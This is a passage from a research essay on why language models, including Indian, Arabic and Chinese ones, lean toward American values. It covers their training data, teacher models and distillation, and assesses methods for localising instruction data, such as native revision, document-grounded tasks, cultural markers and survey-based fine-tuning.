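| Gemma → AryaBhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |

Accuracy on India fell in three of the four pairs and rose in one. Each of the 46 questions about India is worth 2.2 points, so Sarvam-M's loss and AryaBhatta's gain each amount to about one question. Only Gajendra's loss, of nearly six questions, is large. Agarwal and colleagues report even the one-question changes as statistically significant, probably because they asked each model every question 120 times and counted every answer. Repeating a question makes the result for that question more reliable, but it doesn't make the 46 questions a larger sample of Indian culture.

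All twelve models did better on the American questions. With only 20 of them, the American set may simply be easier.

In one NormAd scenario, a guest in India passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral correctly judged this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M judged it acceptable. When the question named only the country, Sarvam-M got 35% of the Indian scenarios right, compared with 61% for Mistral, but it did better on American scenarios, with 60% to Mistral's 56%. This is the clearest sign in the study that a regional model lost something specifically Indian. But when the question spelled out the norm, Sarvam-M was still less accurate than Mistral, by 14 points on Indian scenarios and 11 points on American ones. Part of the loss must therefore come from a weaker ability to apply a stated rule, rather than from missing knowledge of Indian customs.

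The writing experiment tested GPT-4o and Sarvam-M as people might use them. Participants wrote about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and drafted an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions from one of the two models. For food and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, such as pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey, a share similar to GPT-4o's. For festivals, Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas, but it suggested a barbecue to a participant who had chosen India's Independence Day.

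In another group, Sarvam-M was given a standing instruction that the user was Indian. Every first suggestion was then Indian, but the style did not change, and the descriptions were still what Agarwal and colleagues call exoticised, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". Essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly closer in meaning to essays Indians wrote unaided than essays written with GPT-4o were (0.575 against 0.559 on an automatic measure of similarity), and the instruction hardly changed this.

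### What the Indian models learned from

Airavata's developers describe its data in the most detail. Gala, Jayakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Airavata*, began with OpenHathi, a version of Llama 2 that the Indian company Sarvam AI had extended for Hindi. They fine-tuned it on about 385,000 examples in Hindi and English, including 50,000 pairs of translated sentences. This is the rest of the Hindi portion:

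| Dataset | Hindi examples | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 65,228 | Academic datasets, translated |
| LMSYS-Chat | 37,422 | 25 language models, translated |
| OpenAssistant | 16,384 | Volunteers, translated |
| Dolly | 14,880 | Company staff, translated |
| Anudesh | 7,577 | Llama 2 70B, translated |
| wikiHow | 6,055 | Hindi how-to articles |
| Anthropic-HHH | 4,911 | Anthropic's models, chosen by people and translated |

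Gala and colleagues avoided data generated by proprietary models such as GPT-4, partly because licences restrict its use. Language models still wrote the answers in about a third of the examples in their dataset. For Anudesh, Indian contributors wrote the requests, but the answers are machine translations of Llama 2 70B's output. Only the wikiHow articles, 4% of the total, have answers that were not machine-translated. The team filtered the rest by translating each example back into English and keeping those that stayed close to the original, which checks only translation accuracy.

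Human raters who compared answers to 50 Hindi prompts found Airavata well behind GPT-4 in content and in following instructions, but relatively better at writing Hindi as a native speaker would. Such fluency could easily lead users to assume that a model also knows their customs.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, the developers of Nanda and Gajendra also machine-translated English instruction data to train their models. *Decoding the Diversity* (2024), a review of Indian language models, reports that the developer of Tamil-LLaMA translated Alpaca and part of OpenOrca into Tamil. Tasks derived from Alpaca's 175 seeds have therefore shaped assistants for Tamil speakers too.

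AryaBhatta's first fine-tuning stage consisted mostly of mathematics word problems. GenVR's *AryaBhatta GemmaOrca* describes training on 200,000 of them from Microsoft and a Hindi version of the set, followed by conversations in Indian languages. The first stage probably contained little cultural content, since Sahu and colleagues found such content in only 3% of the mathematics requests in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data.

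Sarvam-M has the most elaborate training recipe. *Sarvam-M* reports that Sarvam AI first tried existing fine-tuning datasets and found much of their content biased towards particular countries. The company then kept only the 11.5 million requests and narrowed them to 3.7 million varied, difficult ones in English. Models based on Llama 3.1 translated about a third of these into ten Indian languages. To choose a teacher, Sarvam AI compared answers from Llama 3.3 70B and two DeepSeek models, using a scoring model trained on Gemini's ratings. DeepSeek's R1 scored highest in all ten languages.

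Sarvam AI also identified about 5% of the request-answer pairs as needing local relevance and had a model rewrite those answers for an Indian setting. If that share applies to the whole set, that is about 185,000 answers, far more than CIDAR's reviewers edited by hand. Yet the finished Sarvam model still suggested pizza and Oprah Winfrey to Indian writers.

### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the instruction data

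Llama 2 and Airavata differ in more than translated training data, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. The tests require models to follow instructions, so Agarwal and colleagues used the assistant version of each base model. Airavata's developers started from OpenHathi, which extends Llama 2, and there is no sign that Airavata went through the human-feedback training that Meta gave Llama 2 Chat. Ryan and colleagues had found that Meta's assistant training moved Llama 2 towards American opinion. The lack of that training could therefore explain Airavata's weaker American lean.

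The Indian models also differ from their bases in several ways at once. OpenHathi's developers trained it on more Hindi text, including many translated sentence pairs. Airavata's fine-tuning then added translated requests, answers from other models and a small amount of native Hindi. Any further training can also erase some of what a model learned earlier.

These causes should affect CulturalBench scores differently. If American content in the instruction data displaced Indian knowledge, accuracy on India should fall while accuracy on the United States holds steady or rises. Airavata fits that pattern. General forgetting should lower both scores, as happened with Gajendra and Sarvam-M. AryaBhatta gained a little on India and lost more on the United States, which would be expected if local data had replaced general knowledge. The four pairs show three different patterns, so they don't point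 to a common cause.

Airavata's dataset would allow a cleaner experiment, in which researchers could train one copy of OpenHathi on the 13,632 examples from wikiHow and Anudesh and another on the same number of translated examples from Dolly and OpenAssistant. Chen and colleagues found differences between native and translated data with fewer than 4,000 examples.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the main problem is pretraining. They think a small amount of translated Hindi can't offset web text written mostly by Western users. They point out that Aya had a large multilingual fine-tuning set and still leaned towards American opinion. Krutrim-2 did too, though an Indian company seems to have built it from pretraining onwards. Krutrim says its pretraining data includes English, Indian languages, code, mathematics, books and synthetic data, so the model may have been trained on both Western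 text and other models' writing before fine-tuning began.

However, *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on culture-specific data brought every model it tested closer to the people the model was meant to represent, though it also made the models' answers less varied across cultures. The Indian models may have kept foreign values because their instruction data contained so little about India, rather than because pretraining had fixed those values permanently.

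### Western content in pretraining text

The best evidence for the pretraining explanation comes from models that were never trained on a teacher model's output. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models on Arabic sentences with a gap. They took the sentences from Twitter posts and compiled 20,368 Arab and Western names, dishes, drinks, places and other items to fill the gaps. One group of 250 sentences refers explicitly to Arab culture, for example by mentioning Arab cooking, so only an Arab item fits well.

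Suppose there are $N$ Arab items $a_i$ and $M$ Western items $b_j$ for a sentence $t$. The cultural bias score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the Western item more likely:

$$\mathrm{CBS}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[P(b_j\mid t)>P(a_i\mid t)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A model that used the context correctly would score close to zero, but the models scored roughly 40% to 65%. Several were trained only on Arabic text, such as AraBERT, which predicts missing words and has had no assistant training, so American instruction data can't explain their scores.

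A model that ignored the sentence and had no preference would score 50%, so these results are clearer evidence of a failure to use the Arab context than of a preference for Western items. The models scored about the same on sentences without any cultural cue, which supports this reading. Most multilingual models scored higher than the Arabic-only ones.

Naous and colleagues then looked for the source of the skew in six collections of Arabic text that developers use for pretraining. They built a simple model from each collection by counting four-word sequences, and gave these models the same test. Arabic Wikipedia produced the most Western scores, followed by international news and web pages. Local news and Twitter posts produced the least Western scores. The test sentences also came from Twitter, which may have made the Twitter model's scores less Western, but that wouldn't explain the result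 for local news. Wikipedia's scores were the most Western because many of its Arabic articles are about Western subjects. Developers often treat Wikipedia as one of their best sources, so choosing text for quality can increase the skew.

Naous and colleagues suggest that Western content may enter Arabic pretraining data through machine-translated web pages. They cite an analysis by Thompson and colleagues, which found that a large fraction of text on the web is machine-translated. If they are right, the pretraining and translation explanations overlap. A web page machine-translated from English into Arabic is borrowed text in the same sense as a translated Alpaca task, except that it enters the model earlier and the developer may not know it is there.

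Translation might also affect a model's cultural content through grammar. Naous and colleagues found that Arabic sentences with an English-like structure could make models favour Western items more strongly. Models may have learned to associate such sentences with Western subjects. If the same effect occurs with instruction data, a translation that keeps English sentence structure could lead a model to produce Western content even when the request mentions nothing Western.

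*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) cites evidence for both explanations. BLEnD found gaps of up to 57 percentage points between cultures with a large online presence and those with a small one, as one would expect if knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. But Alwajih and colleagues argue that many Arabic models miss the differences between Arab countries because their developers trained them on machine-translated datasets. The BLEnD finding is a correlation, and Alwajih and colleagues make an argument about many models rather than a controlled comparison.

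### Language skill and cultural fit

If a lack of local text caused the skew, models that are better at a language might also fit its speakers' values better. Rystrøm and colleagues tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked models to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic, counted how many of the invented people were in favour, and compared the counts with real surveys.

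Language skill and cultural fit rose together in Google's Gemma models. In OpenAI's models, they clearly did so only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models fit Dutch values worse. A model's consistency in answering the same question predicted its cultural fit better than its language skill did, so some apparent gains in cultural fit may come from more consistent answers.

Sarvam-M shows a similar split between language and culture. It scored 75% in Indian languages on MILU, a set of Indian exam questions, compared with 59% for Mistral, but it did worse than Mistral on Indian etiquette.

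The differences between languages are hard to explain with either pretraining or fine-tuning alone. Of the six models that Rystrøm and colleagues tested, five were closer to American than to local values when they answered in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Gemma's instruction data are mostly English, so if those data alone determined its values, it should have leaned towards American values in Portuguese too. Portuguese has far more speakers than Danish or Dutch and probably more pretraining text, which might keep the models' answers closer to local values. But national values in these surveys correlate strongly with each other, mostly between 0.7 and 0.95, so the test could easily miss a small American lean.

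### Chinese models on values and politics

Chinese models' answers to value surveys mostly don't resemble those of Chinese people. In tests by Nguyen and Ahmad and by *The Economist*, the models fell in the self-expression half of the cultural map, like American ones. Chinese developers have money, skilled staff and an enormous amount of text in their own language, so the results suggest that these resources aren't enough to give a model local values.

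On political questions, however, DeepSeek's R1 gives stock replies favourable to China, and models in the study that Dolan reports leaned towards their makers' ideology. This doesn't contradict the survey results, which concern different questions. A Chinese company has strong reasons to control how its model answers questions about Taiwan, but few to control its answers about trusting strangers or signing petitions. On such subjects, the model may keep the values it learned from its other training.

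American models could be one source of those values. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). In the same article, an unnamed American official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

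That dispute is about capability, and resolving it would not show where the values came from. A model trained on millions of distilled answers about mathematics and code could pick up little of the teacher's stance on family or religion, but it could pick up a good deal from a much smaller number of answers giving personal advice.

Bhatia and colleagues found that training on American answers can shift a Chinese base model, Qwen 3. But English text in Qwen's pretraining, or assistant training that encourages tolerant and agreeable answers, could produce the same survey profile without an American teacher model. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which distilled answers Alibaba's model learned from and compare the model before and after that training.

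### Students of Chinese teachers

Distillation also runs in the other direction, from Chinese teachers to some models with Western bases. DeepSeek's own Llama students, the simplest example, hardly ever reproduced R1's open censorship, which suggests that distillation does not simply transfer a teacher's political slant to its students.

Sarvam-M is a more revealing case because its developer checked the training data for R1's political bias. The model combines a French base model, mostly English requests, an American judge model and, for at least much of its Indian-language data, a Chinese teacher model. Sarvam AI used Llama 3.3 70B to search the request-answer pairs for bias towards political entities, ideologies, regions, cultural groups, nationalities and races, and it flagged about 0.5% of them. In one published example, a user asks what would have happened if the Democrats had won the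 2010 US midterm elections and redrawn electoral districts to their advantage. The answer states that China does not interfere in other countries' internal affairs and praises the Communist Party's commitment to "a shared future for mankind".

This is unusually direct evidence that a teacher model's political stance can enter training data on a subject unrelated to the teacher's country. Even a 0.5% share could matter, since in *R1dacted* ten censored answers were enough to make a small student model censor most questions on a topic. Sarvam AI replaced the flagged answers using adjusted prompts and R1 1776, a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity had altered to remove its political bias.

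The search was better suited to catching bias for a party, nation or race than less overt cultural values. A sentence about the Communist Party stands out in an answer about American elections. But if a woman in Chennai whose parents have chosen a husband for her is told to follow her own heart, an American model might not flag the advice as unusual. A developer who removes only what Llama flags as biased could therefore rid the data of Chinese politics but leave an individualist lean.

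Nobody seems to have tested whether any of R1's political slant carried over to the finished Sarvam-M. Agarwal and colleagues compared the model only with Indian and American opinion. In one of their published examples, a question about how dangerous Iran's government is to peace, Llama 3.1 gave "a great danger" a probability of 97%, while Sarvam-M split its probability almost evenly between that and "moderate danger". The difference might reflect Sarvam-M's Chinese teacher model, its French base model or just lower certainty. Its answers were still closer to American opinion than to Indian opinion.

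In *Imprinting*, a Chinese teacher model, Qwen3-32B, passed its attitude to harm on to IBM's Granite. But the researchers had given Qwen that attitude themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what an ordinary Chinese teacher model passes on.

Sarvam AI could test this directly with its existing pipeline, which it has already used to score answers from Llama 3.3 and R1 in ten Indian languages. It could have both models answer the same requests, train one copy of Mistral on each model's unfiltered answers, and give both copies the World Values Survey and questions about Chinese and American politics. If the copies differed on politics but not on family and religion, that would suggest that the two teacher models express similar values about private life.

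## Ways of changing the data, and how well they work

Sarvam AI rewrote some training answers for an Indian setting, but its assistant still suggested pizza to Indian writers. Other developers have changed who writes the requests, which teacher model answers them, how much of the data concerns culture, or where the answers come from. Several of these changes improve scores on tests of cultural knowledge, but it is much less clear whether they change a student model's values. The studies that measured opinions found side effects.

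### Requests from local writers

Volunteers wrote requests and answers in more than 60 languages for the Aya Dataset. One request asks about the festival of Baisakh Purnima and why visiting Lumbini is significant. A teacher model working from Alpaca's seeds would be unlikely to generate that request.

Sahu and colleagues checked whether the number of languages in a dataset explains why so many of Aya's requests (68%) have cultural content. They added each dataset's languages one at a time, from largest to smallest. The share of cultural content soon levelled off, while the number of places in the data kept growing. Translating existing requests adds no new places, so a developer who wants more local content needs new sources. Sahu and colleagues cite work by Mora and colleagues as an example of how more varied sources help.

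Aya's volunteers also wrote the answers, so the data can contain local stances as well as local subjects. Chen and colleagues' results with Aya's Chinese portion concern knowledge, so they don't show whether a student model picks up those stances. The volunteers' stances may also not be typical of their countries, because people with the time and equipment to write for an online project are probably younger and better educated than average.

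The main limit is size. Aya has 204,000 items across all its languages, while Dolci, the fine-tuning set for OLMo 3, has 2.15 million.

### Turning documents into tasks

A developer without volunteers can take documents about a culture and have a model turn them into requests and answers. For *CultureInstruct*, Pham, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 2.5 billion web documents. They used keyword lists for 11 topics, such as cuisine and religion, to reduce these to 12 million, then kept the 214,000 that most resembled examples from ten existing cultural datasets.

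An open model called Bonito then wrote the tasks. At first it invented details. Given a text about Vietnamese noodle soup, it asked how long pho takes to cook and answered "a few minutes", which the text didn't say. Pham and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write 15,400 examples and trained Bonito on them. The improved version produced 1.5 million tasks, and about 430,000 remained after the team removed near-duplicates. These tasks are all in English and cover 183 countries.

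The table shows four of the seven models that the team trained. The opinion columns give the Jensen-Shannon distance from survey answers, multiplied by 100, so lower is closer:

| Model | CulturalBench, % correct | Distance from American opinion | Distance from Chinese opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8 → 59.5 | 65.5 → 55.7 | 65.1 → 59.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 47.6 → 67.5 | 64.8 → 63.2 | 64.5 → 63.1 |
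| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.9 → 71.4 | 62.9 → 55.8 | 63.1 → 57.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 65.1 → 74.0 | 61.3 → 55.7 | 65.8 → 57.0 |

The gains in knowledge are large, and the biggest model scored slightly higher than GPT-4o (73.0). On a test of etiquette, the smaller Llama model improved from 59.5 to 73.0 for the Middle East. Three of the four models in the table lost up to two points on American and European etiquette, which seems small compared with the gains.

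Some of the improvement comes from several existing cultural datasets that the models trained on alongside the generated tasks. These included the training portion of CANDLE, and CANDLE was also one of the tests.

Pham and colleagues interpret the opinion results as better alignment with human values. But the models moved closer to opinion in all four countries tested (the United States, China, Japan and Germany), which could happen if they had spread their probability more evenly across the answers. The smaller Llama model was slightly closer to Chinese opinion than to American opinion before training, and clearly closer to American opinion afterwards. The larger Qwen model leaned less toward American opinion after training than before. Learning facts about many cultures doesn't seem to move a model's opinions in any consistent direction.

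The dataset also contains little about private life. Only 4.35% of it concerns social life, because things that mostly happen at home, such as arguments between parents and daughters, are harder to collect from the public web than festivals and recipes.

### Native revision at a larger scale

CIDAR's volunteers localised about 9,000 translated items by hand. Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *MIDB*, did the same kind of work in 16 languages. Professional translators and editors revised 36,800 request-answer pairs from machine-translated versions of Alpaca. This took 485 person-days, at about 76 pairs per person per day. At that rate, revising all 52,000 Alpaca tasks in all 16 languages would take about 11,000 person-days. The team instead trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to imitate the revisions in the most heavily revised 30% of the pairs, then had it rewrite the complete datasets.

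The team classed 53% of the revisions as localisation and the rest as corrections of poor content or translation errors. For example, the original answer to a Japanese request for three common punctuation marks gave English ones. The instructions also covered "ideological localisation", for cases where religion, history or local media would lead to a different answer. This comes closer to addressing stance than CIDAR's instructions did, but the published breakdown doesn't count it separately from changes such as using a more natural local expression.

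Liu and colleagues trained one set of Llama 3 8B students on the original translations and another on the rewritten versions, then tested both on everyday knowledge with BLEnD:

| Language | Original translation, % correct | Rewritten, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| Greek | 18.7 | 22.0 |
| Spanish | 25.0 | 28.5 |
| Indonesian | 20.6 | 25.3 |
| Korean | 18.5 | 24.2 |

Scores improved in all five languages, but even the best student answered fewer than three in ten questions correctly. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the experts. The rewriter was already a finished assistant and a newer model than the students, so the students may have gained from its knowledge as well as from the revisions it had learned. A comparison with rewrites from an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 would separate these effects. It would also show whether the rewriter had passed on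 its own leanings, as rewriters did in *Imprinting*.

### Choosing a teacher

Developers often pick the largest teacher model available. In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) tested whether this is a good choice, using ten teachers and six languages. They trained 240 student models on more than 1.4 million examples generated by the teachers.

Each teacher's score combines the quality of its data with its students' results. Data quality covers the variety of the requests and answers, a rating from a judge model, and how predictable the answers are to the student's base model. For the students, the team measured how much of the gap between the base model and a finished assistant each one closed:

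$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{s_{\text{student}}-s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{assistant}}-s_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $s$ is a score on a test. The team averaged the result over three tests, then standardised the combined scores so that zero is average. Google's Gemma 3 27B came first with 0.73, just ahead of Cohere's Aya Expanse 32B with 0.71. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.14, below the much smaller Gemma 3 4B (0.47). Neither a model's size nor its benchmark results significantly predicted how good a teacher it was, though with so few teachers the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

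This ranking is weak evidence about culture. The one student test of the three labelled "culture" is Global-MMLU Lite, a set of exam questions that native speakers adapted from English, and it measures knowledge rather than stances. None of the data-quality measures checks for local content, and the predictability measure may even penalize it, because a base model trained mostly on English text could assign a low probability to the name of a Javanese dish. A teacher could rank first and still tell every Arabic speaker to put their own wishes before their family's. Miranda and colleagues warn that a teacher's cultural biases will propagate to its students, but their score doesn't measure this.

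Their advice to use a teacher from the student's own model family when the best teacher is unknown may also help hidden preferences pass to the student. For the Qwen and OLMo students, the matching teacher was an assistant built from the student's own base model. Tang and colleagues found that hidden preferences passed far more strongly between models with a shared base, so a developer who worries about them might prefer an unrelated teacher, even if quality suffers somewhat.

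The best way to use a teacher varies too. Miranda and colleagues had teachers write both requests and answers, translate English requests and answer them, or answer existing requests in the target language. In Indonesian, Aya Expanse scored 1.61 when it answered existing requests and 0.04 when it wrote its own, while Gemma 3 27B scored 0.05 when it answered existing requests and 1.19 when it wrote its own. So developers can't assume that existing requests in the target language will produce the best general assistant, even though those requests are the most likely to have local content.

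Another option is to collect answers from several teachers and keep the best one for each request. This can only work if at least one teacher writes a suitable answer. Suppose each of four teachers recommends deferring to one's parents in 10% of its answers to requests for family advice, independently of the others. Only 34% of the requests would then have such an answer, so even a native reviewer could choose one for at most 34% of them. An American ranker would probably choose one less often.

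### Selecting or labelling cultural examples

Sahu and colleagues also tested whether developers could make better use of the cultural content already in their data. They translated 50,000 English requests from Dolci into 66 other languages, which gave 3.1 million training examples.

In one experiment, they selected the 475,000 examples that their labelling model had marked as cultural and used them to train Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual assistant with 3.35 billion parameters. In the other, they started from the base model and trained one copy on all the examples and another on the same examples with labels attached, which they call markers. The table gives accuracy on each test, including BBQ, so higher is better throughout:

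| Model | NormAd (social norms) | BLEnD (everyday facts) | BBQ (stereotypes) | MGSM (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 70.8 | 32.8 | 67.0 | 60.1 |
| The same, after the cultural examples | 71.0 | 32.0 | 67.0 | 55.1 |
| Base model, all examples | 65.4 | 30.0 | 41.3 | 55.1 |
| Base model, all examples with markers | 73.4 | 29.0 | 47.3 | 55.1 |

Training on the cultural examples lowered the mathematics score by five points and brought almost no cultural benefit. The examples came from translated English requests, so they probably contained little that the assistant didn't already have. The labelling model also tended to count translation tasks as cultural, whatever their subject. Sahu and colleagues suggest that data written or collected for its cultural content may work better than a filtered general dataset.

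Markers gave a much larger gain on NormAd. A marker is a short label for an example's kind of cultural content, subject, task, location or language. The team put markers at the end of each request and again at the start of the answer. They removed all the markers from the request in half of the examples, and also dropped about half of each example's markers at random. A model trained this way learns to write missing markers itself. If asked whether a guest should pass the salt with her left hand, it might first write that the question concerns social behaviour in India. It then predicts its answer from text that includes those words, which should give Indian norms more influence on the answer.

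Markers may have helped with norms but not with facts because they prompt a model to use what it has already learned. A model may have learned the norm that a NormAd story tests but fail to apply it without a reminder. BLEnD's questions depend on particular facts, and if the model never learned what people in Indonesia usually eat for breakfast, adding the label "Indonesia" won't supply the answer.

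Sahu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and others are possible. Their instructions to the labelling model illustrated the cultural categories with examples from NormAd and BBQ but not from BLEnD, so the labels may suit those two tests better. The markers for subject, task and language could also have produced part of the gain. Even with markers, the model still scored far below Tiny Aya Global on BBQ.

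### Survey answers as training data

Developers can also train a student directly on what people in a country say they believe. *CultureLLM* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by a team based mainly at Microsoft, used 50 questions from the World Values Survey. For each of nine cultures, the team averaged the answers of respondents from one or two countries, using Jordan and Iraq, for example, to represent Arabic culture.

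Fifty examples are too few for fine-tuning, so GPT-4 reworded each question several times, while the answers stayed the same. A filter removed versions whose meaning had changed too much. A program then marked words that could vary, and GPT-4 supplied synonyms. Five versions of each question and two variants of each version yielded 500 new examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the result cost about $6 per culture. Performance declined with more than 500 new examples.

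The rewording sometimes changed a question's meaning. One survey question is whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life, but one of the paper's examples of an equivalent question is about bringing "vanity" to one's parents. A student trained on that pair would learn to answer the reworded question with the answer to the original. Such mistakes were probably uncommon, since 50 people with a strong background in English rated the similarity of 100 sampled pairs at 4.6 out of 5.

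The tuned models beat GPT-3.5 by an average of 8.1% across 59 test sets, though they did not clearly beat it in Korean. Most of these tests involve detecting offensive language, hate speech or spam. Li and colleagues chose the survey as their source because of a theory that people's attitudes are consistent with their behaviour, but recognising spam in Turkish requires little knowledge of Turkish values.

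*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the method with newer open models and found a simpler explanation for some of the gains. Training on survey questions had apparently taught the models to answer multiple-choice questions. A pretrained Llama 3.1 8B improved from 23.8 to 27.2 on similar tests, while its share of unusable answers fell from 20% to 15%. The assistant version also gave fewer unusable answers, but its score dropped from 30.0 to 28.0.

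If the models had learned anything specific to a culture, the Korean version should do best on Korean tests and the Turkish version on Turkish tests. Adilazuarda and colleagues measured this for ten cultures with

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

where $M_{j,i}$ is the score of the model trained on culture $j$ when tested on culture $i$. For the Llama assistant, $D$ was 0.76, so the model trained on a culture reached on average only 76% of the best score for that culture. Adding NormAd's stories about acceptable behaviour raised $D$ to 0.89 and improved the average test score by 11 points. In Gemma and Qwen assistants, the stories raised $D$ by only 0.02 and hardly changed the test scores. Adding Wikipedia articles as well brought $D$ back to 0.76 for Llama and below its original level for the other two.

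The measure has a serious weakness, because identical answers from all ten versions would make every ratio 1 and give $D$ its maximum value. Qwen's high score of 0.92 with survey data alone might therefore mean that its versions had learned their own cultures well, or that they had barely changed.

### How survey training flattens opinion

*Aligned but Flattened* tested models more directly, on the survey's own questions. The researchers trained six models on the answers of 20 respondents from each of 14 countries, then had them answer as other respondents from the same countries. Agreement with those respondents' actual answers rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points.

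The researchers also measured how much answers differed between people from different countries, on a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer. Real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards. Versions trained without the Americans and Australians lost about as much variety, so the cause wasn't an excess of Western respondents.

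The tuned models didn't always converge on the majority's answer. Asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models answered "not very much" every time. The researchers suggest that "not very much" is a safe choice because it is close to several common answers. But always answering "somewhat" would have scored higher on the paper's measure of agreement.

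More data doesn't prevent the loss. Ziaei trained a version of Tulu 3 on 100,000 survey answers, each with a short description of the respondent. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 49.7% to 57.9%. That is higher than the 52.6% it would have scored by giving every respondent the most common answer to each question, but lower than the 63.2% it would have scored by giving the most common answer in each country, which nobody could do without knowing the answers.

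Some loss of variety is unavoidable, because a description of about 60 words can't determine a person's opinions. Ziaei estimates that an ideal predictor with the same descriptions would keep about 31% of the human spread on average. The tuned model kept only 16% for Ethiopia and 11% for Nigeria, so it missed differences that the descriptions could have helped it predict.

Ziaei tried to restore some variety by sending 5% of the questions to an untuned model. On a held-out set of answers, the overall spread rose from 51% to 62% of the human level, and Nigeria's rose from 13% to 36%, while accuracy fell by 1.3 points. The predicted distributions became only slightly more similar to the real ones, which suggests that much of the added variety must not have matched the real variation. Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers in proportion to their popularity made the problem worse, since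 a model can maximise that reward by always giving the most popular answer.

### The circularity objection

The cheapest way to get data for a culture is to prompt a Western teacher model to write as one of its members, such as a Nigerian mother or an Egyptian student. This seems circular, because the data meant to correct the student model's outsider skew comes from an outsider's picture of the culture. For a similar reason, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 reword questions but not answer them. They warned that a culturally biased model could produce wrong answers if it wrote cultural data directly.

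Generating more data from the same teacher doesn't correct the teacher's skew. Suppose 70% of people in a country would advise a daughter to wait for her parents' blessing, but the teacher gives that advice in only 50% of its answers when it writes as someone from that country. A student trained on a million of these answers will learn the 50% rate more precisely than one trained on a thousand, but that rate is still 20 points too low. If the same teacher checks the data for realism, it will probably approve answers that share its skew. Adding answers written by people from that country would reduce the error.

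The outsider's picture can be fairly accurate on average: the models that Daryani and colleagues tested came fairly close to a country's survey averages when the prompt named it. It is weaker in detail, as with Sarvam-M's exoticised descriptions, and less varied. A developer who relies on role-play may therefore get roughly the right average from stereotyped characters.

A teacher model can write synthetic data from local documents or survey answers instead of from memory, and native speakers can correct what it writes. The results support these methods for factual knowledge. CultureInstruct raised CulturalBench scores by about 9 to 20 points in the models in the table, and MIDB's rewritten data improved BLEnD scores in all five languages tested.

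Grounding synthetic data in documents makes it only as local as those documents. CultureInstruct's documents were all in English, and a travel article about Hanoi also gives an outsider's view. GPT-4o's examples also influenced which questions Bonito generated about each document. Reviewers are limited by the tasks they are given. MIDB's experts could replace English punctuation marks with Japanese ones, but they were revising Alpaca's tasks and were unlikely to turn a request about punctuation into one about caring for an elderly mother-in-law.

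Survey data answers the objection most fully because the opinions come from the people themselves, but it doesn't include their reasons. A student model may learn that most Jordanians want to make their parents proud without learning how a Jordanian aunt would talk to a niece who wants to study abroad. NormAd's stories may have helped the Llama model because they show norms in particular situations.

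These methods remain mostly untested for values. None of these studies gave the same requests for advice to a teacher model playing a role, a teacher model with local documents and a group of local writers, then trained a student model on each set of answers and compared the students' stances. Such a comparison would need only a few thousand requests.

### Should a model match its country's average?

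Many of these methods assume that a model for Kenya should give the answers that Kenyans give on average. Doing so would correct a lean toward foreign views and give developers a measurable target. It can also make a model more useful. Li and colleagues complain that GPT-3.5 often answered culturally sensitive questions with neutral appeals for respect, while their tuned models gave clear opinions.

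One of Ziaei's test questions asks whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Kenyan respondents' answers averaged 3.4 and varied widely. The tuned model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries where interviewers had asked the question, and GPT-4o did the same without survey training. That answer fails to predict what Kenyans say, but it is the right advice for a Kenyan husband, and training the model to match the national average would make that advice worse.

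An average can also misrepresent the people it comes from. If half of a country strongly supports a policy and half strongly opposes it, the average answer is neutral, even though nobody gave that answer. Adilazuarda and colleagues point to work on "pluralistic alignment", whose supporters want models to reflect the values of several groups rather than a single average.

Matching the whole distribution of opinion avoids this problem when researchers use a model to simulate a survey, but it makes less sense for an assistant. If 30% of a population thinks that a daughter must obey her parents, a model that matched the distribution would tell about 30% of the women who asked, chosen at random, that they must obey. Each woman would see only one answer and couldn't know that others had been told the opposite.

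For personal advice, a better aim may be for the model to draw on the range of local opinion, the reasons behind it, and what the user says about her situation. It could then suggest that the woman in Lagos whose parents object to her fiancé ask a respected uncle to speak to them, and also tell her about couples who married without approval. A model could do this well and still score poorly against a national average, because a survey records one answer per question and good advice may need to discuss several.
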